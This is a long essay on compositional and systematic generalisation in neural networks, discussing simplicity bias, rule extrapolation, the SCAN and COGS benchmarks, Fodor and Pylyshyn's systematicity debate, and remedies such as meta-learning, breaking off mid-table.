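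The result changes if we write the rules as a table of permitted moves. In the first part of the table, each a adds an item to a pile. The first b removes one item and switches to the second part, where each further b removes another. No legal string has an a after a b, so the second part needs no entry for a, and a machine that stops when it finds no entry will stop after "aba". The stopper is now the shortest program, and the total counter needs an extra entry. Both notations are natural, but they give different shortest programs because they have different defaults.

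### Which rule networks learn first

Even if no completion is correct in general, networks might share a bias towards simple ones. As evidence, Mészáros and colleagues tracked the probabilities that a Transformer gave to all eight-letter strings while it learned a^n b^n. The probabilities were roughly even at first, but by the 600th pass through the training data, the network gave higher probabilities to strings that obeyed R2, and by the end of training, to strings that obeyed both rules. They argue that R2 is simpler to generate than the two rules together, so a learner with a simplicity bias would learn it first.

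This order fits their theory only loosely. Suppose a source obeys R2 by choosing the numbers of a's and b's with separate coin tosses. On the coin-tossing version of a^n b^n, it loses an average of 2 bits per string because it can't predict when the b's end. If its program is ten bits shorter than one for both rules, an ideal Bayesian learner would stop preferring that source after about five strings. By epoch 600, the Transformer had seen all 128 training strings hundreds of times. The order in which it learned the rules may reflect how easily training finds each one. R2 is easy to find because a model only needs the previous letter to avoid putting an a after a b.

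The other architectures give mixed support. An LSTM also learned R2 first, but it soon gave the highest probability to strings obeying both rules. Before any training, Mamba already gave the highest probability to strings obeying R2, so that preference came from the architecture or the starting weights. Mészáros and colleagues show one run for each architecture. None of these runs tests whether R1 is simpler than stopping, because the order in which a network learns legal strings doesn't determine what it does after "aba".

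### Simple sequences in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested larger models for a simplicity bias. They generated number sequences from short formulas that combined the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. GPT-3 models assigned exponentially lower probability to more complex sequences, and the largest model assigned more probability to simple sequences than much smaller models did.

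GPT-3 had been trained on human text, which contains many simple sequences, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 networks with random weights. Each network generated ten binary tokens, and this time they measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that repeats to form it. Only four of the 1,024 possible sequences consist of a repeated block of one or two tokens, but the networks produced these far more often than uniform random choice would. The bias towards simple sequences was even stronger in trained GPT-2 models.

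So part of the bias exists before training, but it is a bias towards repetition, in a measure that counts repetition as simple. As with copying, a network that continued "aba" by repetition would follow R1 only if it stopped at the right point. Goldblum and colleagues also note that a Transformer does a limited amount of computation per input, so it can't implement many algorithms that have short programs. It may therefore be unable to implement the rule with the shortest program on a universal machine.

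Sterkenburg raises a similar doubt about a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues. They measured simplicity with a standard compression algorithm and found that a small network with randomly sampled weights computed simple functions more often than complex ones. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but sees little reason to treat that compressor as a stand-in for a universal measure of simplicity.

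### The simplest function on unseen inputs

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) describes a network's preference more precisely. Its networks learn functions of bits, each 1 or −1, from training data that leave out some combinations of bits completely. Any such function can be written as a weighted sum of products of bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the largest product. The paper finds that several kinds of network tend to learn the minimum-degree solution, which fits the training data and puts as little weight as possible on large products.

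Suppose the target is the product of two bits and the combination (−1, −1) never appears in training:

| First bit | Second bit | In training? | Target: x × y | Minimum-degree solution: x + y − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 1 | −3 |

Both functions fit the first three rows, but the second, x + y − 1, has degree 1, while the target has degree 2. On the missing combination, x + y − 1 gives −3, a value that never occurs in training. When Abbe and colleagues embedded this task in inputs of 15 bits, a Transformer learned a function very close to x + y − 1. They also prove that a simpler network, with random features and one trained layer, approaches the minimum-degree solution as the number of input bits grows.

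Majority voting gives a less strange result. If three people vote yes (1) or no (−1), and the first two never both vote no in training, the minimum-degree solution is (x + y + 2z − xz − yz)/2. When the first two do both vote no, this equals 2z − 1, which is positive if the third person votes yes and negative otherwise. The third voter decides the outcome alone, even though the first two already form a majority for no.

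So even a strong simplicity bias can lead to the wrong rule. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that a minimum-degree solution ignores every input position that never varied in training. If the correct function depends on one of those positions, the minimum-degree solution must get some larger inputs wrong. Abbe and colleagues suggest that other kinds of simplicity, such as symmetry or a short description, may suit reasoning tasks better.

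### Exceptions to the simplicity bias

The preference for low-degree functions weakens in some settings. Abbe and colleagues trained a Transformer on the product of four bits, with one bit fixed during training and no other bits in the input, and the model almost recovered the full product. When they added a few irrelevant bits to the input, the preference for the simpler function returned.

Their main Transformer also reads the whole input at once, whereas autoregressive language models use causal attention, in which each position has access only to itself and earlier positions. One test used causal attention and 16-bit inputs. The target was the product of the first two bits, x × y, and x was always 1 in training, so the minimum-degree solution is y. Without added position information, the network learned 0.45y + 0.55xy. When x is −1, this equals −0.10y, which is close to neither the minimum-degree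 solution, y, nor the target, −y. With position information, the network learned 0.83y + 0.17xy, which is much closer to the minimum-degree solution. For most other positions of the two bits, the network ignored the fixed bit almost completely, with or without position information.

Different measures of simplicity can also favour different functions. Abbe and colleagues discuss an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which Transformers had to learn to tell whether all the input bits were true. The networks didn't learn the minimum-degree solution. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the networks learned the function with the shortest program in RASP-L, the restricted language that imitates a Transformer's operations. Measuring simplicity in such a language might be a sensible way to predict what Transformers do, but that wouldn't make their completions correct.

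Networks also do not always learn the same simplest rule. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* reports on 79 autoregressive Transformers with perfect in-distribution accuracy on question formation. On the test questions, some followed the linear rule and others the hierarchical one. If they shared a strong bias towards a single simplest rule, they would all have followed it. The result is still compatible with a weaker simplicity bias if the two rules are about equally simple for a Transformer.

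Goldblum and colleagues attribute good generalisation mainly to the architecture, but the optimiser may matter as well. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flat regions of the loss, gives Transformers a weaker simplicity bias than ordinary gradient descent does, and that this is a key reason the method generalises better. Simplicity bias here means learning the dominant directions of variation in the data first, so this notion of simplicity again differs from program length.

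*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proposes adding a preference for short descriptions to the training objective, so that the preference no longer depends on which architecture and optimiser happen to be used. The developer would still have to choose how to measure description length, and that choice could determine how the model completes a prefix like "aba".

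## Why systematic generalisation depends on these completions

Few people will ever care how a model completes "aba". But tests of systematic generalisation use prefixes of the same kind, and there people usually do agree on the right completion. The argument that connects the two has four steps:

1. A test of systematic generalisation withholds some combinations of familiar parts from the training data.
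2. A prefix that contains a withheld combination has probability zero under the training distribution.
3. The training loss does not constrain how a model completes a prefix with probability zero.
4. So a low loss neither implies that a model is systematic nor explains why it is. Something else must.

### "Jump" and "jump twice"

The SCAN benchmark is small enough for us to check every step, since its grammar has 13 words and allows 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced it in *Generalization without Systematicity* to test whether networks can translate simple commands into actions. For example, "run twice" becomes RUN RUN, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP.

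In the best-known test, the training set contains "jump" by itself and all the commands without "jump". Of the commands that the grammar allows, this leaves 13,204 for training and withholds 7,706. A person who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" should have no trouble with "jump twice".

If we write each example as a single text, such as "run twice → RUN RUN", the command and the arrow form a prefix. The prefix "jump twice →" then has probability zero under the training distribution. Lake and Baroni used separate networks to encode the command and generate the actions, but the argument still holds because the loss weights each command by its frequency in training, which is zero for "jump twice".

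Two rules fit the training data. The general rule translates the verb and repeats the result if "twice" follows. The jump exception does the same unless the command contains "jump", in which case it writes a single JUMP and stops.

| Command | In training? | General rule | Jump exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | yes | RUN | RUN |
| run twice | yes | RUN RUN | RUN RUN |
| jump | yes | JUMP | JUMP |
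| jump twice | no | JUMP JUMP | JUMP |

Both fits give the correct actions probability 1 on every training command, so both have zero loss on the actions. They also agree on the first action after "jump twice →", and differ only after "jump twice → JUMP", where the next output is another JUMP under the general rule and the end of the sequence under the jump exception. A softmax network can come as close as we like to either fit.

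The training data offer some support for the jump exception, though it may look contrived. JUMP appears in only one training text, where the sequence ends right after it, so a network that relied only on the previous token would stop after JUMP.

### What the first networks did

Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read and write one token at a time, and trained each five times. The table gives the average accuracy of the best configuration on each test.

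| Withheld from training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
| "turn left" in combination with other words | 90.3% |
| "jump" in combination with other words | 1.2% |

The configuration that did best overall scored only 0.08% on "jump", although it was more than 99.5% accurate on the training commands. The general rule is a shorter program than one with an exception for "jump", which needs an extra instruction, so these networks weren't guided by a preference for short programs.

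The four-step argument applies to "turn left twice" as well as to "jump twice", yet networks got most of the "turn left" commands right. So a probability of zero doesn't predict failure. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the networks had produced the action LTURN in many contexts during training, because commands such as "walk left" also require it, but had never produced JUMP next to another action.

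The network did well with "turn left", but its errors were odd. In a typical run, it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". *Compositionality decomposed* describes a similar result for convolutional networks, which did better than recurrent ones on SCAN but made unsystematic errors.

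The random test is easier for a different reason. Its commands are merely unseen, and their parts appear in many training commands. Vegner and colleagues suspect it tests only weak systematicity in Hadley's sense, but they class the "jump" test as an attempt to measure strong systematicity without recursion.

### COGS and its spread across seeds

SCAN covers very little English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a larger benchmark in which networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Its training set of 24,155 examples has deliberate gaps. For instance, "hedgehog" appears as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but never as an object. The generalisation set covers 21 such cases with 1,000 examples each, including sentences like "The baby liked the hedgehog".

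Kim and Linzen trained three kinds of network, with five seeds each. All three scored between 96% and 99% on new sentences from the training distribution, with little variation between seeds. On the generalisation set, the results were much lower and less stable:

| Network | Generalisation accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 35% | 6 points |
| LSTM, reading left to right | 32% | 6 points |
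| LSTM, reading in both directions | 16% | 8 points |

As with the fine-tuned BERT networks, the random seed mattered mainly outside the training distribution. We would expect this if the loss does not constrain the model's outputs on the withheld combinations. But the averages understate what Transformers can learn, since Csordás and colleagues later reached 81% on the same test with longer training and different settings.

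Eighteen of the 21 cases require lexical generalisation, which means using a familiar word in a familiar structure where it has not appeared before. The other three require structural generalisation, where the sentence structure itself is new. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training, but the test uses them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". The original networks scored at or near zero on all three structural cases.

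Two of the structural cases involve deeper nesting than in training and require variable names that never occur in the training formulas, so errors on them don't purely reflect a failure to combine familiar parts. But Kim and Linzen found that wrong names were seldom the only problem. In 90.3% of the errors on these cases, the network ended its output too early.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

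Specialised methods have largely solved SCAN, but ordinary training still fails on it. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% for a system that learned from randomly generated grammars rather than from SCAN itself. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) trained ordinary two-layer Transformers on the "jump" test with four weight-decay schedules, and none of the models translated any test command correctly.

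On COGS, only the structural cases remain difficult. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) presents a system that scores 100% on all 18 lexical cases and 0% when the subject is a phrase like "the cake on the table". According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), the standard test of structural generalisation is now SLOG, which keeps the COGS training set and adds 17 structural cases.

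Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, raised the average accuracy of small Transformers on most of the SLOG cases from 27.7% to 47.7%, mainly by making the training sentences more varied. They also doubt that such benchmarks measure a single ability, and cite earlier work in which benchmarks of compositional generalisation ranked the same models differently.

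### Does web-scale text withhold anything?

The designers of SCAN and COGS could withhold combinations because they generated all the training data. Nobody controls a large language model's training data in this way. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation*, point out that ordinary pretraining text may contain the words of COGS in the positions that the benchmark withholds. A high score from a model pretrained on such text is therefore weak evidence of compositional generalisation.

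Even web-scale text lacks most possible combinations of words. With 10,000 nouns, 5,000 verbs and 1,000 adjectives, there are 5 × 10^17 sentences of the form "adjective noun verb adjective noun", although many make no sense. A collection of 10^13 tokens has room for about 10^12 sentences of ten tokens, so it can contain at most two in a million of these combinations.

But nearly all the missing sentences are merely unseen, like the random fifth of SCAN held out for testing, so a model that mishandled them would have a high test loss. Lake and Baroni make a similar point about machine translation, where networks do well even though most sentences are new. So a low loss on natural text implies some compositional generalisation, and the argument's conclusion is too strong for these combinations.

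The argument still holds when a whole kind of combination has negligible total probability, which is what "probability zero" should mean for natural text.

Lake and Baroni tested how well a network generalises a newly coined word. They trained it to translate short English sentences into French, and included 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" with the translation "je suis daxiste". They then tested it on eight new sentences with "daxy", such as "he is daxy", and it translated only one correctly. It got all eight right with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions. The network was small and dates from 2017, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

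Artificial tasks are another way to find rare combinations. *COGITAO* (2025) gives models puzzles that require several transformations of a coloured grid, such as moving a shape and then rotating it. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did reasonably well on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. Newer models have replaced both, and outsiders can't check what either had seen in training.

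A combination can also be new without being very different from the training data. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* warns that some supposedly out-of-distribution benchmarks may only test robustness to small changes. It cites experiments in which small Transformers handled slight shifts in numerical inputs but failed as the shifts grew.

### Does a shared representation settle the matter?

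A more serious objection is that a network uses the same weights for "jump twice" and "run twice", and the loss does constrain how those weights handle "run twice". If the network represents "jump" much as it represents "run", what it has learned about "twice" should carry over to "jump twice".

Lake and Baroni measured the similarity of these representations by the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The commands closest to "run" were "look" at 0.73 and "walk" at 0.65. The closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) connects the failure to this gap, because the network couldn't apply what it had learned about similar verbs to "jump".

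So a shared representation would help, but the training data don't force the network to adopt one. The only example with "jump" requires the network to write JUMP and stop, which it can do however it represents the word. When Lake and Baroni added eight combined commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones reached 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. These additions also make possible some prefixes that the original training data ruled out, so the network has to generalise less.

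A designer can instead force the network to treat the verbs alike. Kim and Linzen mention a 2020 network by Gordon and colleagues that did well on SCAN because of a built-in symmetry called permutation equivariance. If we swap two verbs in a command, the network's output must change only by swapping the corresponding actions. Once we pair "run" with RUN and "jump" with JUMP, the training example "run twice → RUN RUN" determines that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Networks with this symmetry can't make the jump exception, so among them the data identify the completion.

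But the symmetry doesn't come from the data. Suppose "jump" were an irregular verb, and "jump twice" meant a single JUMP. The training set would be the same, and the network with the symmetry would get the command wrong. Building in the symmetry is therefore a strong inductive bias.

*Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for COGS. It works out which expressions we would have to treat as equivalent for the training data to license each unseen combination. These equivalences come from outside the data. The paper presents the resulting operations as candidate inductive biases but doesn't train a model to test them.

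### How other training data affect a withheld combination

Training data can make a network more systematic even without built-in symmetry. Moisio and colleagues added up to 90 invented verbs, such as "qwert", to SCAN and used them freely in combinations. The training sets were nearly equal in size, and "jump" still appeared only by itself. With no added verbs, Transformers scored close to zero on combinations with "jump". With 90, their mean accuracy was as high as 93%.

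The prefix "jump twice →" has zero weight in the loss whether there are four verbs or 94, so the extra verbs must affect its completion through weights that the network shares between commands. A plausible explanation is that a network can easily learn a few verbs separately, but when there are many, it is easier to learn to treat them all the same way. Wold and colleagues likewise find that performance rises with the entropy of the parts in the training data, which is higher when there are more parts and they occur about equally often.

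Moisio and colleagues also added variety to the noun phrases in COGS and tested Transformers on sentences whose subjects were phrases like "the cat on the mat". In every training set, such phrases appeared only as objects. Each row below includes the additions in the rows above it.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple noun phrases, and "a cat on a mat" as object only | 1.7% |
| plus phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
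| plus the same kind of phrase as objects | 16.8% |
| plus adjectives | 26.0% |
| plus relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| plus plurals | 69.3% |
| plus more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| plus two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

The first row already includes extra sentences made by swapping words, so the larger amount of data doesn't explain the improvement. The results varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of up to 18 points in the middle rows. The verb tenses, which add no new kind of noun phrase, made little difference.

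These results are good evidence that Transformers can generalise to new structures, but they are consistent with the claim that the loss doesn't determine the completion. A model could fit all 94 verbs with the general rule and still make an exception for "jump" without increasing its loss. The change is in how often ordinary training leads to the general rule, which depends on both the data and the network's inductive bias.

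Accidental patterns in the data can lead a network to learn the wrong rule. In COGS, each variable in the formula is numbered by its word's position in the sentence. Phrases with "on the plate" occur only as objects in the training data, so they never receive the low numbers that subjects do. A network that links these phrases to high numbers fits the training data perfectly, even though the designers did not intend this pattern. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that such details cause many of the failures. Moisio and colleagues report that its remedies, adding filler words like "um" and moving phrases to the front, raised accuracy from 0% to 20.5%.

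### Is it a fair test?

It may be unfair to mark a network wrong when the training data don't determine the answer. Moisio and colleagues discuss a 2019 proposal by Geiger and colleagues, under which a training set is fair if it includes every operation applied to every kind of argument. New nouns as subjects pass this test because all simple nouns contribute to the formula in the same way, but "the cake on the table" as a subject fails because the training data never combine a subject with that kind of phrase. In 2025, Jabbar and colleagues went further and called this COGS case ill-posed.

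Moisio and colleagues reply that the condition may be sufficient for fairness but can't be necessary. People readily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never encountered, so we can reasonably expect the same of a model meant to generalise as people do.

Whether a test is fair doesn't seem to depend on whether it tests words or structures. Even for "jump twice", the training data determine the answer only if we assume that "jump" is the same kind of word as "run". Without that assumption, a rule that treats "jump" as an exception also fits the data. Every test of this sort relies on some agreement about which things belong together. A low score therefore shows that the network's inductive bias differs from the one the designers had in mind, which is useful to know if we want models to generalise as people do.

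### From parts to wholes, and from wholes to rules

SCAN tests compositional generalisation in the usual direction, from parts to new wholes. Mészáros and colleagues class rule extrapolation as compositional generalisation too, although it goes the other way. Both tests use prefixes with probability zero:

| | Combining parts | Rule extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | "jump", "run", "run twice" | "ab", "aabb", "aaabbb" |
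| Test prefix | "jump twice →" | "aba" |
| Successful completion | JUMP JUMP | b, then stop |
| What the network must do | put familiar parts together | keep one rule when another fails |

The two cases also differ in what makes a completion correct. "Jump twice" is a valid SCAN command whose meaning follows from the intended grammar, whereas the correct completion of "aba" depends on what the user wants.

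No published experiment seems to test whether success at systematic generalisation predicts success at rule extrapolation, or the reverse. Neither ability logically requires the other. A model could translate every proper SCAN command correctly but stop whenever it receives an improper one, such as "twice jump". It would be perfectly systematic within the language but unable to extrapolate its rules. Conversely, the total counter completes "aba" correctly, but if we introduce two new letters, c and d, it has no way to treat them like a and b.

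A network that represents its rules separately might do well on both tests, which is some reason to expect a connection. But Moisio and colleagues cite several studies in which networks had compositional representations and still did not behave compositionally. Success on one test doesn't reliably carry over even to other tests in the same direction. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that a method that recombines fragments of training examples scores 82% on the "jump" test but under 52% on SCAN tests designed to contain as many new combinations as possible.

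In a fairly simple direct experiment, researchers could train networks on strings such as "aabb", "ccdd" and "aadd", where any of several opening letters can pair with any of several closing letters, but leave out one pairing. They could then test the same networks on the missing pairing and on prompts like "aba". With enough seeds, this would show whether the networks that combine letters well also preserve R1 (equal numbers of a's and b's).

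### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

The distinction between being able to behave systematically and having a reason to do so is older than modern language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed human systematicity to structured representations made of symbols, with mental operations that depend on how the symbols are arranged. The same symbols and operations therefore serve for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". They argued that a neural network could just as easily learn one sentence without the other.

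Paul Smolensky replied that networks can represent structure too. In his tensor product representations, a network stores who does what by combining a vector for each role with a vector for whoever fills it. Suppose that John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), and that the network keeps the lover in the first row of a grid and the loved one in the second:

| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
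| Lover | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Loved one | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

Both sentences use the same two vectors, and a network that can read one grid can read the other. In full-sized versions, the role vectors spread this information over the whole grid, so no single row represents the lover.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected this reply in 1990. They objected that the parts of such a representation are not really present in it, so they can't cause anything, whereas a symbol has to be present whenever the structure that contains it is. They also argued that showing a network can be systematic isn't enough. If we can equally well build a network of the same type that understands only one of the two sentences, the architecture doesn't explain why people always understand both.

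This closely resembles the problem with low loss. The general rule and the jump exception both fit the training data, so the fit can't explain why a network follows one and not the other. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) argues that Transformers should be capable of the whole COGS task, including its structural cases, and that the problem lies in learning. If that is right, Transformers can be systematic, but their architecture alone doesn't ensure that they will be, which is the position Fodor and McLaughlin described.

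Other connectionists tried to answer with experiments. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes the evidence as inconclusive. Hadley's 1994 review concluded that none of the networks he examined was as systematic as people are. In 1998, Phillips found that networks did not always generalise to new pairs of items, while later studies by Wong and Wang and by Brakel and Frank found systematic behaviour in recurrent networks trained on language. By Fodor and McLaughlin's standard, even repeated successes would show only that networks can be systematic.

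Another reply is that the same objection applies to symbolic systems. Kenneth Aizawa, among others, argued that a symbolic system can also understand "John loves Mary" without understanding "Mary loves John", if its rules allow only John to be the lover. The jump exception is another example, because it is an ordinary symbolic program with one extra instruction, and it is not systematic. So using symbols doesn't explain systematicity by itself either. We also need to explain why the system has general rules instead of special cases.

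Some critics also doubt that people are as systematic as the argument requires. Kim and Linzen give the example of "donate". We can say "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", although "give" allows both orders. Speakers have to learn where a pattern stops as well as how to extend it. This weakens the claim that human language always follows general rules, but it doesn't justify a network's failure on "jump twice".

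Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument concerns the architecture of the mind and the representations inside it, while the argument from zero-probability prefixes concerns training data and outputs. The second argument applies to any learner that fits the same data, including one that searches for symbolic programs. Fodor and Pylyshyn also assumed that people are systematic and asked for an explanation. For language models, it is often unclear whether they are systematic at all, as the spread in scores across random seeds on COGS illustrates.

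They also differ in which explanations they would accept. If a Transformer learns to handle "jump twice" because its training data contain 90 other verbs, its inductive bias and the variety of the data explain the result. Fodor and McLaughlin would probably not have been satisfied, since the same architecture fails when the data contain only four. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains that neural networks still lack human-like systematic compositionality. But someone who only needs a model to complete new combinations correctly can accept that it depends on its training data, provided it works reliably.

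## What can make systematic completions reliable

When the training data leave a completion open, a developer can try to make it identifiable, or settle for making the desired completion more likely. Researchers have studied four main remedies:

| Remedy | Does it determine the completion? |
|---|---|
| Restrict what the model can compute | Yes, but the completion is correct only if the restriction suits the task |
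| Train on many small languages | Yes, for new languages of the same kind |
| Use more varied data or a larger model | Only for the combinations that the new data include |
| Teach the parts and hope that the model combines them | No |

### Three prices that determine a fourth

Suppose a model has to complete prompts such as "a large coffee costs", and the training text gives three of the four prices:

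| | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Small | £2 | £1 |
| Large | £3 | missing |

An unrestricted model can give any price for a large tea. A model that can only add an amount for the size to an amount for the drink must give £2. The larger size adds £1 to the price of a coffee, so it must also add £1 to the £1 price of the smaller tea. With ten sizes and 100 drinks, 109 well-chosen prices would determine all 1,000 for such a model.

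If the model can only multiply the two amounts, the answer changes to £1.50 for a large tea, because a large coffee costs 1.5 times as much as a small one. Each restriction makes the completion identifiable, but they can't both be right.

Reliability also depends on which pairs the training text includes. Suppose it gives only the prices of a small coffee and a large tea, both £2. All four words now appear in training, but the additive model could price a small tea at £1 and a large coffee at £3, or a small tea at £1.50 and a large coffee at £2.50. The data determine only that these two prices add up to £4. One more price, such as that of a small tea, would link the two pairs and determine the remaining price.

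### A theorem about composition

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, prove a more general result for properties that vary continuously. Their main example is a picture of two simple shapes, called sprites. A list of numbers z1 describes the first sprite's position, shape, size and colour, and z2 does the same for the second. The process that generates the data has the form

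f(z) = C( φ1(z1), …, φK(zK) )

Each component function φk turns one description into an intermediate result, such as a picture of one sprite on its own. The composition function C combines these results, for example by laying one picture over the other. The model has the same form and the same C, but it has to learn its own component functions. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. C and all the component functions, both true and learned, are differentiable. The component functions are continuous, and the output of C changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its inputs.
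2. Each component on its own takes the same range of values in training as in the test.
3. The training examples lie in an open set, which leaves room to vary each property slightly. For every value of a component, there is also a finite set of training examples that share this value and together reveal the whole component. Formally, the derivatives of C with respect to that component's result, summed over these examples, have full rank.
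4. For at least one training example, the learned component functions give the same results as the true ones.

The conclusion is that a model that matches f everywhere on the training distribution also matches it everywhere on the test distribution.

The proof is easiest to follow when C adds two components. If we change z1 slightly and keep z2 fixed, any change in the output comes from φ1. The training data therefore determine the slope of φ1 at every value of z1, and we can reconstruct φ1 by adding up the slopes from the point where the model is known to be right. When one sprite can hide another, this step needs the third assumption, because changing a hidden pixel has no effect on the picture. Every pixel of the sprite at the back has to be visible in at least one example.

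Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theorem by training networks on pictures in which one sprite varied freely while the other stayed at or near a standard form. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

| Network | R², training combinations | R², all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in composition | 0.948 | −0.500 |
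| Built-in composition | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Built-in composition, some positions missing from training | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The first two networks fit the training combinations about equally well, but only the one with built-in composition generalises. In the last row, the errors occur exactly at the missing positions, which violate the second assumption. But another network scored 0.979 on all combinations even though it violated the third assumption, so the assumptions, though sufficient, are not necessary.

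The theorem is hard to apply to language. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that the composition function for language is unknown and that a model would have to learn it. Their proof requires a perfect fit to the training distribution and doesn't bound the errors of a model that fits almost perfectly. It also relies on derivatives, which aren't defined for a discrete choice like the one between "jump" and "run".

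Other theorems apply more directly to language models. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), Ahuja and Mansouri proved in 2024 that sequence models, including Transformers and recurrent networks, can generalise to unseen lengths and token combinations. The proofs assume, among other things, that the model can represent the true function and that the training tokens are diverse enough. The 2025 paper gives its own condition for compositional generalisation, which requires the architecture to match the structure of the task but doesn't require the composition function to be known.

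### What a fixed representation can and cannot learn

A learning method can impose a restriction even if nobody designed it to. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study kernel models, which keep their internal representation fixed and train only a final linear layer. Very wide networks can behave almost like this, because their internal representations hardly change during training. The theory assumes that how similar two inputs are depends only on how many components they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as it is to a red square.

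With enough features, such a model can fit any training set. But its output on a new combination is always a sum of values, one for each component and one for each smaller combination that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. A combination of two components contains no smaller combinations, so the model adds one value for each component, as in the additive price list.

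This rule separates the tasks that the model can generalise from those it can't:

| Task | Can the model generalise? |
|---|---|
| Add the hidden values of two symbols | Yes |
| Infer an order: A > B and B > C, so A > C | Yes |
| Use a context to decide which of two features matters | In principle, if training pairs the context with each feature |
| Infer sameness: A = B and B = C, so A = C | No |

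The model fails at sameness, even though the last two inferences look alike. Suppose A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another, and the correct output is 1 for "same" and −1 for "different". If the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all missing from training, the model's output for each is the sum of one value for the first item and one for the second. The outputs for AC and DF therefore have the same total as the outputs for AF and DC, because both totals use the same four values. The correct totals are 2 and −2, so training on the other pairs cannot fix the error unless the representation changes.

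The model can also get tasks wrong that it is able to represent. On a training pair, it stores part of the answer in a value for that particular pair, and a new pair has no such value. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In the addition task, the training set contains every pair in which at least one symbol comes from a set of p symbols. If S is the share of the representation devoted to each symbol, the model multiplies the correct answer for a new pair by

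m = p × S / (1 + (p − 2) × S)

Suppose each symbol gets 40% of the representation and the pair gets the other 20%. If every training pair must include the symbol for zero, p is 1 and m is 2/3, so the model's answer to 3 + 4 is about 4.7. With p = 3, m rises to 0.86 and the answer to 6.0. The error disappears only if the representation contains nothing specific to the pair.

A second failure, shortcut bias, affected the task in which a context determines which feature matters. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. The kernel models either relied on this shortcut and got every test item wrong, or learned the rule and got every test item right, depending on their representations.

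Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained several kinds of deep image network on similar tasks. A conjunction-wise additive model predicted the networks' responses well, and the networks underestimated new sums and scored below chance on the hardest context task. They did not test large language models, and networks that change their representations during training may not be restricted in the same way. But the results undermine the idea that representing the parts separately is enough for a model to generalise correctly.

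### Practising on many small languages

A developer can also change which prefixes occur in training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) do this with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). They trained a standard Transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 episodes, each with a different small language.

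In the language they later used for testing, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Three other words are functions:

- "dax fep" gives red, red, red.
- "wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green.
- "dax kiki lug" gives blue, red.

A training episode has up to 14 study examples like these, followed by up to ten queries with new combinations. The network receives the study examples together with a query and has to produce the answer. Because the words change meaning from one episode to the next, the network can't memorise that "dax" means red. It has to work out the meaning from the study examples and use it to answer the query.

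Unlike ordinary SCAN training, MLC penalises a network for treating a word like "jump" as an exception. Many training queries combine words in ways that the study examples don't show, so a network that handled a word correctly only on its own would answer these queries wrongly and have a higher loss.

Lake and Baroni gave the test language to 25 people and to the network. The scores below come from the most systematic training run, with answers sampled from the network's probabilities.

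| | People | MLC network |
|---|---|---|
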